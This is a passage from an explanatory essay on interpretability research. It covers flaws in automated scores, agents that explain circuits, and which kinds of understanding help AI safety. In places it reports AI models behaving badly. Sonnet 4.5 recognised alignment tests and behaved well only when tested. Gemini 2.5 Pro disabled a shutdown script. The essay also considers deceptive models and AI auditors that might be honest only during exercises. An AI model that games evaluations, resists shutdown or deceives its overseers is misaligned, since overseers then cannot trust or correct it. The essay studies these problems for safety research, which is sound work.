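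The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which token it received. Its latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens, and "active on the word 'river'" is a short description that is easy to test. In the trained models, latents in later layers depended less on single tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas. A latent does not get a higher fuzzing score for depending less on single tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that such scores are useful but insufficient, and recommend comparing them with scores from random networks.

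This matters for the per-weight test, because most of its predicates also look up a single token. The test is partly protected because a predicate has to account for a weight's effect on the loss, and a random network already predicts poorly, so its weights have little effect to account for. A random network would have been a useful control, but none of the four models in that study was one.

A latent can also get a high score while missing much of what its description covers. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages similar to those that activate a latent, then checked how often the latent activated on them. Of 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched passages don't explain these failures,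 since human raters judged 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of those that did activate it.

Only about 6 per cent of the high-scoring latents had this problem severely, but it could mislead anyone who relied on the labels. Someone who trusted the label "harmful requests" would expect the latent to respond to every harmful request, when it might respond to only some.

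### Scores without explanations

A judge's score is evidence about an explanation only if the judge needs the explanation to achieve that score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that simple rules can beat language models on some of these tests without using the explanation.

Chen looked at fuzzing results that Neuronpedia stores for 500 latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small. The passages that activated each latent were 17 tokens long and usually had the strongest activation on the ninth token, so that token was nearly always marked, but it was almost never marked in the other passages. A rule that answered yes whenever the ninth token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which had read the descriptions.

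The stored results don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software. If the marks in the non-activating passages instead fell at random, the rule's accuracy would be 0.880, and its advantage would no longer be clear. But a rule that used only the number of marks reached an accuracy of 0.969, and that result doesn't depend on the uncertain part of the reconstruction.

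The data that OpenAI released for simulation in 2023 have a similar problem, because they list the five sequences that activate each neuron most strongly before the others. For 400 neurons, Chen predicted activity on every token of those five sequences and none elsewhere. The average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the sequences, so it couldn't have used this rule. The comparison shows how much of the score comes from knowing which passages activate a neuron, without knowing which words in them do.

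The language models may still have used the descriptions. Chen cut new passages at random points, so that a token's position gave no clue to the answer, and tested a commercial model called Jev on them. Its average correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between latents. Chen also found no clear evidence that the flaws had changed which latents ranked highest. But a balanced accuracy of 0.84 is unimpressive on a test where a rule that ignores the description scores 0.97. Chen recommends reporting the score of the best such rule beside every result.

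Jedryszek and Crook found that a language model could do well on an intruder test by noticing only the most obvious property of the examples. They studied latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Given five examples per question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the intruder in 34.3 per cent of 5,640 trials, against 20 per cent for guessing. A rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted got 36.3 per cent. A latent passed if the intruder was found at least half the time. With Claude, 17 of the 141 latents passed, and 16 of those 17 also passed with the rule.

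The type of amino acid is a real property, so these latents may be interpretable. But the test gives little evidence that Claude recognised anything about the structure or function of the proteins. When Jedryszek and Crook checked separate written descriptions of the 17 latents against biological databases, every claim about the type of amino acid held up, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about its context (such as whether it binds zinc) did. They suggest using intruders with the same amino acids as the other examples, so that the judge has to notice something else.

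The test could also fail latents for reasons unrelated to the latents themselves. One latent failed even though the databases supported its description, which involved zinc binding. On 20 latents with known meanings, Claude scored 17 per cent when limited to 16 tokens per answer and 97 per cent when allowed 512. The study covers one layer of one protein model. It has no human judges, so it can't show whether people would have relied on the same shortcut.

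### Scores that change from run to run

If a score measures a property of a unit, it should stay much the same when researchers repeat the test with different examples. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, using about 250 latents in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the body of text, the random choice of examples, the language model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing, and a test called purity, which measures whether a latent's strongest activations all fall on the concept it supposedly represents.

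On every test, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of sparse autoencoder. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 per cent. When a study finds one autoencoder more interpretable than another, the difference may therefore come from how the researchers ran the test.

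The average score can stay the same while the ranking of latents changes. If two latents score 0.8 and 0.6 with one set of examples and 0.6 and 0.8 with another, the average is 0.7 both times, but the ranking has reversed. Van der Ben and colleagues found something close to this with real latents. The average detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. But on every test except fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring latents from two random sets of examples overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or less.

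Some variation in scores is legitimate, since a latent for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But that can't explain why scores changed between random samples of the same text, or why fuzzing scores changed so much when the researchers only reworded the descriptions. They measured reliability as the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between latents. After rewording, this share was 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation in the two models, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, but they compared averages over 100 latents, which should be steadier than scores for single latents.

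Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim checked for this problem directly with ten new samples. In their sparse models, 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores came from real differences between weights. In Pythia-70m, only 47 per cent did, so about half of the variation came from the choice of text. A consistent score could still measure the wrong thing, and van der Ben and colleagues stress that they tested only for consistency.

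### Explaining whole circuits

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can explain a whole circuit, rather than a single unit, once someone has found it. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits with written explanations of 163 components.

The circuits come from small transformers that other researchers built from short programs and then retrained to make their weights more realistic, so each component's purpose is known in advance. One program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. In the transformer built from this program, a layer of neurons detects each "x" and an attention head averages the results, much as the bracket circuit averages its signal for opening brackets.

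Khan and colleagues built an agent called HyVE, which can use different language models. For each component, it examines activations or attention patterns, proposes a role, and writes and runs code to test the proposal by intervening on the component. If the test refutes the proposal, it tries again, making at most three attempts. Finally, it assigns the component to one of five categories, describes its role in words, and states what the whole circuit does. Two language models graded the written answers, after a check on a small sample showed that their grades largely agreed with people's. The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 1, with half marks for partly correct descriptions of a component.

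| Language model | Category of component | Description of component | Task of circuit | Share of code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The category scores look better than they are, because one category covers 72 of the 163 components. An agent that always chose it would score 0.44. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best agent averaged only 0.59 on them.

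An agent can also state a circuit's task without understanding the circuit, because it sees examples of inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same language model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. A correct statement of the task is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands how the circuit performs it.

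HyVE's own tests helped. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the task score fell from 0.83 to 0.69 with Gemini and from 0.75 to 0.65 with Claude. The three stronger models nearly always made proposals that fit what they had observed. Most problems came later, when they designed incomplete tests or wrote code that failed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only about half of its code ran. Better tools might fix many of these problems.

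The benchmark's circuits average only 1.94 components, although each component is a whole attention head or layer of neurons. To try a more realistic case, Khan and colleagues used a 10-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, and had people grade the models' descriptions. Claude got 8 right and GPT-5.4 got 6. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got 1 right and 7 wrong. It often inferred that a component caused the answer just because the component's activity was related to the answer. A high score on small artificial circuits may therefore be weak evidence of how well an agent will explain a circuit in a real language model.

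### Short descriptions and human understanding

A high automated score shows that a language model can use a short description to predict something about a unit. This is evidence of human-understandability to the extent that a person could use the description in the same way. People may often be able to, since the descriptions are in English or simple Python, and the typical predicate in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study is at most four lines long. Human and model judges also ranked latents similarly in Paulo and Belrose's intruder tests.

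But a person can use a description to make predictions without understanding the unit. One of the predicates in the per-weight study is true if the current token is "th", "ode" or "b". A reader can apply this rule to new text and predict where the weight should matter, but probably still wouldn't know what the weight is for or why those three tokens belong together.

The reader in these tests is also a language model, with some knowledge of almost every subject. A description that mentions a protein motif may be enough for the model or a biochemist but useless to most people.

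A low score is even weaker evidence about understandability. The weight that scored −0.98 with one kind of predicate and 0.83 with another was equally understandable both times. A score can be low because the description language is too limited, the examples are unrepresentative, or the judge has too little space to answer.

Researchers could measure the link directly by giving people the same descriptions and passages as the language models, and giving a control group shuffled descriptions. If people with the unshuffled descriptions did much better than the control group, and their advantage grew with the automated score, the score would be a reasonable proxy for people's ability to predict single units, though not yet whole circuits.

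The link could also weaken if researchers optimise the score. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that one could train a network to increase its share of interpretable weights. Since their predicates work best for weights that respond to particular tokens, such training might produce more of those weights and move the rest of the computation into places the test doesn't cover. The score would improve, but a person might understand the network no better than before.

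## Which notion matters for safety

Whether people need to understand a network at all depends on what the understanding is for. Some researchers who hope interpretability will make AI safer want compact circuits that anyone can check. Others in this group want people to understand how models work, and still others would judge every method by whether it helps with a real safety problem. People might also be able to leave the understanding to other AI systems.

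In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field to find out whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They think it is unclear whether current methods can address failures that behavioural tests handle badly, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. They treat ambitious, pragmatic and automated interpretability as separate orientations with different goals and assumptions.

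### Compact circuits as evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Gao and colleagues suggest that weight-sparse models could be valuable for making one. Explaining everything a leading model does would take too many resources, so they propose explaining only its behaviour on a narrow set of inputs that matter for safety, such as those involving deception, refusal or goal-seeking. A developer would train a sparse model on those inputs, with bridges to the dense model that people use, and read the sparse model's circuits.

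The case for aiming at compact circuits has four premises:

1. A safety case needs evidence that people outside the company can check.
2. Anyone with the weights and the prompts can recount a circuit's edges and rerun the ablations.
3. Researchers make faster progress on a quantity they can compute, because they can try many training methods and keep the best.
4. Programs can read circuits too, and simpler circuits give them better material. Gao and colleagues suspect that automated interpretability is held back mainly by a lack of good basic units.

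There is some evidence for the third premise. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) compares his team's circuits with the well-known 2022 circuit for naming the right person in a sentence with two names. The older circuit contains 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total, and leaves the neurons unexplained. The new circuits use half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviours he considers about as complex. He admits that the comparison is uneven, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret.

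Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked in a comment on Gao and colleagues' announcement how the method would scale, since the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The 9-edge circuit for closing quotation marks took about a day to interpret. If the circuitry for goals had 100,000 edges, one person would need about 30 years to interpret it at that rate. A circuit with a repeating pattern would take less time, but there is no reason to expect the circuitry for goals to have one.

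One answer is to study narrower behaviours, as the safety-case proposal does. Another is that researchers may learn from small models what to look for in large ones. Leo Gao expects recurring motifs, and thinks researchers would learn a lot about building an interpretable GPT-2 from an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1. Both answers are still unproven. The published tests of bridges concern quotation marks and colons, which are much simpler than deception. Gao also says that randomly selected neurons and connections are generally not nearly as interpretable as those in the circuits his team isolated. A circuit for goals would probably include many parts that nobody had selected for their clarity.

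A circuit that explains a model only on a narrow set of inputs can also miss unsafe behaviour, because whoever chooses the inputs may leave out the ones that trigger it. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 prompts that might lead a model to deceive people, and finds a compact circuit that explains its answers to all of them. If the model deceives people only when it controls a bank account, and no prompt gives it one, the circuit won't account for that behaviour. Even on the chosen prompts, a small circuit can pass an ablation test and still misdescribe how the model works.

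Outsiders can check that a circuit has 40 edges, but a 40-edge circuit for deceiving people is no safer than a 4,000-edge one. To know whether a circuit is a reason for concern, someone or something has to work out what it does. Compactness at best makes this easier, so a safety case needs more than a compact circuit.

### Predicting what nobody has tested

The argument for human understanding starts from the limits of testing:

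1. Developers can't test a model in every situation it will face, and a model may behave well because it recognises a test.
2. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.
3. Someone who knows how the model works can predict what it will do in situations that nobody has tested, as Gao and colleagues did with long nested lists.
4. So people need to understand how the model works.

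Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defends the first two premises in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that developers can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour without understanding a model's internal mechanisms, and so they struggle to rule it out. He compares testing for deceit by talking to the model with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may reveal something, but nobody should rely on it. He makes a similar point about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. People now discover a jailbreak only by finding a prompt that works, and Amodei hopes that looking inside models could let developers block jailbreaks systematically.

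Leo Gao compares understanding a model to using a debugger. A programmer without one adds print statements and learns a little from each run, while a debugger can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. The comparison is most relevant when two explanations of a model predict the same behaviour. If an honest model and a scheming one would give the same answer to every question in a test, repeating the test can't distinguish them, but looking inside them might.

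His other reason is that future systems will probably be very different from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working. Similarly, a programmer who fixed a fault by changing settings at random can't predict which update will bring it back.

Leo Gao, however, wants researchers to understand networks fully, though he accepts that this may be impossible, whereas Amodei wants a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of problems, including deceit, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. When he wrote, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. A scan can detect a problem without anyone understanding the whole network, just as a doctor can find a tumour without understanding the whole body. Amodei's essay therefore supports the premises above better than it supports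 the conclusion.

The first commenter on Leo Gao's essay argues that full human understanding is unattainable, because a model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thinks even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. At one minute per feature, reading 30 million labels would take about 250 working years, and reading a billion would take more than 8,000. Someone who read them all would know what the features were but not how they worked together.

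The commenter considers two ways to weaken the goal. The first would require only that a person could answer any particular question, given enough time to look up the relevant parts. But to be certain of the answer, they would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network changes it. The second would require only that the answer be more reliable than one from a less ambitious method. The commenter doubts that even this is practical, partly because networks compensate when researchers switch parts off, and asks why anyone would still call the project ambitious.

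*The Limited Upside of Interpretability* objects more broadly that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in the exact environment in question. This is good advice when developers can reproduce the environment. But they can't safely test what a model would do if it had real power over people, and the model may recognize a simulation. The essay allows that coarse models of an agent could make reliable predictions of a limited kind. The prediction about long nested lists was of this kind.

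Another reply appears in the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), an essay by Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Readers discuss how anyone could prove that a model contains no circuit for deception. One reader suggests that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part. This would remove any deception circuit in the remaining 0.1 per cent, so nobody would need to prove that there had never been one.

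This would be an advantage of understanding over detection, but it is far off. Another commenter knew of no explanation that covered more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models it was meant to explain. Leaving out what researchers don't understand also harms performance. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into pieces became much worse at predicting text when it ran only on the pieces marked as important. And parts that make sense individually may combine to do something nobody expected.

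### Usefulness on a task

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team wants artificial general intelligence to go well, and it argues that understanding is valuable to the extent that it serves this goal. Partial understanding has already helped with real safety problems, while near-complete understanding still seems far out of reach. Researchers can also easily fool themselves about their progress. The team therefore recommends choosing a safety problem, finding a "proxy task" that tests progress on current models, and trying the simplest methods first.

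Its main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it noticed one, so the tests were measuring how well it could recognise them.

Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector to reduce this awareness. To make such a vector, a researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, for instance whether the situation looks like a test, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. If the difference on two channels is (2, −1) and the activations on a new prompt are (5, 3), subtracting the vector gives (3, 4), which should make the model treat the situation less like a test. With a vector made from one pair of prompts, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved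 in roughly 8 per cent of cases, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years developing, did no better.

The researchers didn't need a compact circuit or a complete understanding of what was happening inside the model, and their understanding was in fact highly incomplete. A better understanding would have made the result more convincing. The DeepMind team notes that the vector might have contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened, but says researchers need to check for it.

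DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders is mainly a warning about measurement. In 2024, the team judged its autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active latents. The scores improved, but nobody could say what error was low enough, or what a lower error allowed researchers to do. The team learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on the latents would work better on unfamiliar data, which they mostly did not. Edge counts have the same problem. A 16-fold reduction in circuit size is impressive, but safety researchers can't tell from it what they can do that they couldn't do before.

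In an essay giving his personal views, Nanda argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to make safeguards against superintelligence highly reliable without major breakthroughs. He tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He once thought interpretability was the only realistic way to achieve this. He now thinks this view relies on holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability also fails, and he recommends using several imperfect methods together.

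The value of a portfolio depends on whether its methods fail in different cases. Suppose that each of three methods misses 10 per cent of deceptive models. If their failures are independent, only 0.1 per cent of deceptive models evade all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001), which would meet Nanda's standard. But if 5 per cent of deceptive models can evade all three, the portfolio can catch at most 95 per cent. A method based on the model's internals could therefore be worth adding even if it is less accurate than a behavioural test, as long as it catches models that the test misses.

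Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are harsher critics. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they conclude that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and they blame a flawed foundational assumption. The DeepMind team, by contrast, credits interpretability with discoveries, such as that language models plan ahead and represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists practical benefits, including better vision models and better alternatives to transformers. Those examples show that interpretability has been useful, but most of them made models perform better, which does not necessarily make them safer.

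*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues more specifically that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. DeepMind has examples for and against this claim. The team can't think of a method that it would expect to beat steering in the audit of Sonnet 4.5. But it didn't need to look at Gemini 2.5 Pro's internals to find out why the model sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model's written reasoning showed that it was confused by instructions both to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. Once the prompt stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

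The pragmatic approach has its own problem. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work on a model's internals takes more resources than behavioural methods but has to beat them on the same tasks, so the work that survives is whatever scored well, whether or not it produced understanding. A proxy task can fail in the same way as an edge count. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lied strategically.

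A signal can also become unreliable once developers act on it. If they keep changing a model until a deception detector stops flagging it, they may get an honest model or one whose deception the detector misses. One commenter on Leo Gao's essay thinks ambitious interpretability would be less vulnerable to this, because researchers who understood the cause of the deception could remove it directly.

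The DeepMind team accepts part of this criticism. It tells researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy task could differ from the real goal. It also counts understanding as a possible task. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether others who don't know it can find it. Or they can use an explanation to predict what an intervention will do, then test the prediction. This is close to the idea of understanding as an ability, so the team disagrees with Leo Gao mainly about how much understanding researchers should aim for.

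The team thinks that if AGI arrives soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models, so methods that work now have a good chance of working on them. Leo Gao expects AGI to look very different, so he thinks general knowledge is more worth pursuing. The team replies that much existing interpretability research wouldn't transfer to a very different system either.

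### Do more interpretable features work better?

If interpretability made tools more useful, the choice between understanding and usefulness would matter less. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this for sparse autoencoders. They trained 90 autoencoders across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, then compared each one's automated interpretability score with how well its latents could steer the model.

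The interpretability score came from a language model that took the detection test. To measure steering, the researchers added a latent's direction to the residual stream as the language model wrote. A judge, also a language model, gave the text between 0 and 2 points for expressing the intended concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three,

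3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, slightly below their ordinary average of 1.67. If any of the three ratings is zero, the score is zero, so a latent that fills a text with references to cake still scores zero if the text is unreadable.

Wang and colleagues then compared every pair of autoencoders to see whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs where it did minus the share where it did not, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent if the two scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for the sparsest autoencoders and slightly negative for those with about 520 or 820 active latents. These differences are uncertain because there were only 15 autoencoders at each sparsity level.

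A weak relationship makes sense because the interpretability score measures how well someone can predict when a latent is active, while the steering score depends on how the latent affects the output. A latent might be active whenever a text mentions cake but have little influence on whether the model writes about cake.

The researchers then selected latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering by 52.5 per cent on average over the best earlier selection method. Among these latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero and was sometimes negative.

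This second result is less damaging than it sounds, because the paper's outline of the analysis compares interpretability with the *gain* in steering from selection. Suppose one autoencoder has an interpretability score of 0.9 and its steering score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, while another scores 0.8 for interpretability and its steering score rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The more interpretable autoencoder still steers better, but it gained less because it started higher, so interpretability would correlate negatively with the gain.

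So the study is good evidence that an automated score is a poor way to choose a steering tool. It provides much less evidence about the value of human understanding, which it did not measure, or of compact circuits, which it did not study. Steering a model towards an arbitrary concept is also only loosely related to safety.

### Leaving the understanding to AI systems

If reading a network takes thousands of working years, AI systems will have to do most of it, and Gao and colleagues think that they may be needed to make sense of large circuits. The argument for going further and letting AI systems do the understanding is roughly this:

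1. Overseers need correct answers to questions such as "will this model deceive its users?"
2. They can use a correct answer without understanding how anyone reached it.
3. AI systems could examine far more of a network than people can.
4. So it may be enough for an AI system to understand the network and report the answer.

Nanda takes the possibility seriously. He calls a large number of AGIs doing interpretability research an anomaly that he can't reason about well, and says they might, for instance, inspect every latent in detail. He sees more capable AI helpers as basically the only way to reach high reliability. Even so, he would probably prioritize using them to supervise and control other systems directly.

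A human overseer who relied on such a report would have to trust that the AI system had examined every relevant part of the network, tested its explanation properly, and reported its findings honestly. If the system was derived from the model it examines, it may share that model's flaws or goals. One commenter on Nanda's essay worries that even with an almost perfectly reliable system, people would still be delegating parts of their oversight, which creates further ways for AI to go wrong.

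People could rely less on trust by checking a sample of the system's claims. Suppose it makes 10,000 claims about a network, and an overseer tests 300 chosen at random and finds no errors. If 1 per cent of the claims were false, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the overseer can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. That still allows for almost 100 false claims, which may be acceptable if they are honest mistakes, but a dishonest system might need to lie only once, about the part of the network that matters.

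Overseers could also hide problems in test models and see whether the AI system finds them. In a similar exercise with people, Anthropic had a "red team" give a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and "blue teams" try to discover it. Several blue teams succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. The DeepMind team is cautious about one such exercise because participants also had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good search could find the answer. An AI auditor might also recognise the exercise, as Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests, and be honest only during it.

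Compact circuits are more clearly useful for safety when people use them to check an AI system's claims about a network than they are on their own. The system could search a large network and present a small circuit as evidence for its claim. People could rerun the ablations and test the predictions without repeating the search. They would have to take less on trust, though they would still depend on the system to have chosen the right circuit. This works best for claims that a mechanism is present. If the system reports that a network has no mechanism for deception, it has no small circuit to present as evidence.

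Barez and colleagues discuss guardrails for automated interpretability and ways to combine it with human analysis. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. A person who has seen a clear explanation from a capable system might mistakenly trust a model more than someone who has seen no explanation.

### What each use requires

For **detecting a known problem**, usefulness on the task matters most. Developers with examples of harmful requests can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, and measure how often it is right. Nanda calls himself "a big convert to probes" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Developers can use a probe without understanding why it works, but understanding helps them deal with its mistakes. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 99 per cent of harmful requests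 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. About 99 per cent of its alarms will be false. Someone who can find out what set off the alarms will deal with them faster and may see how to improve the probe.

Circuit size is least helpful for **finding an unknown problem**. Pruning starts from a chosen task, so researchers have to suspect a problem before they can look for its circuit. This would change if people could read sparse models without task data, as Gao and colleagues hope. For now, tools that suggest possibilities nobody had thought of are more useful. The DeepMind team deprioritised sparse autoencoders but still considers them powerful for this purpose. A person or an AI system then has to recognise that a feature is concerning, so a description they can understand matters more than a small circuit.

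The strongest reason to want human understanding is to predict behaviour that developers can't safely test. For ordinary inputs, running the model is easier and more accurate than relying on any explanation. But developers can't reproduce some situations, and the model might detect that others are artificial. An explanation that has already predicted surprising failures elsewhere provides some evidence about those situations, unlike a small circuit that nobody understands. An AI system could make the predictions instead, but people could check them only in situations they can reproduce.

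**Assuring a third party**, such as a regulator, requires evidence that an outsider can check and that bears on safety. An outsider can check circuit size, but it doesn't bear on safety, because there is no edge count below which a model becomes safe. A developer's statement that its researchers understand the model may bear on safety, but an outsider can't easily check it. It would be better for the developer to write down predictions in advance, along with the circuits behind them, and for the regulator to test them on prompts and interventions it chooses.

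Even then, evidence from a model's internals may persuade fewer people than visible bad behaviour. One commenter on Nanda's essay, who works on controlling untrusted AI systems, is somewhat sceptical that such evidence could convince others that a model is deceptive. Another replies that it would be suspicious if a model showed signs of thinking about complex bioengineering while writing a cake recipe. That would be a good reason to investigate, but a feature that seems to represent bioengineering might also respond to yeast in the recipe.

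Amodei expects tests of models' internal workings to become a key part of how developers assess their most capable systems. But when he wrote, he opposed requiring such tests by law because it was unclear what companies should be required to do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Under such a rule, a company could report a steering experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 without claiming to have found compact circuits or to understand the whole model.
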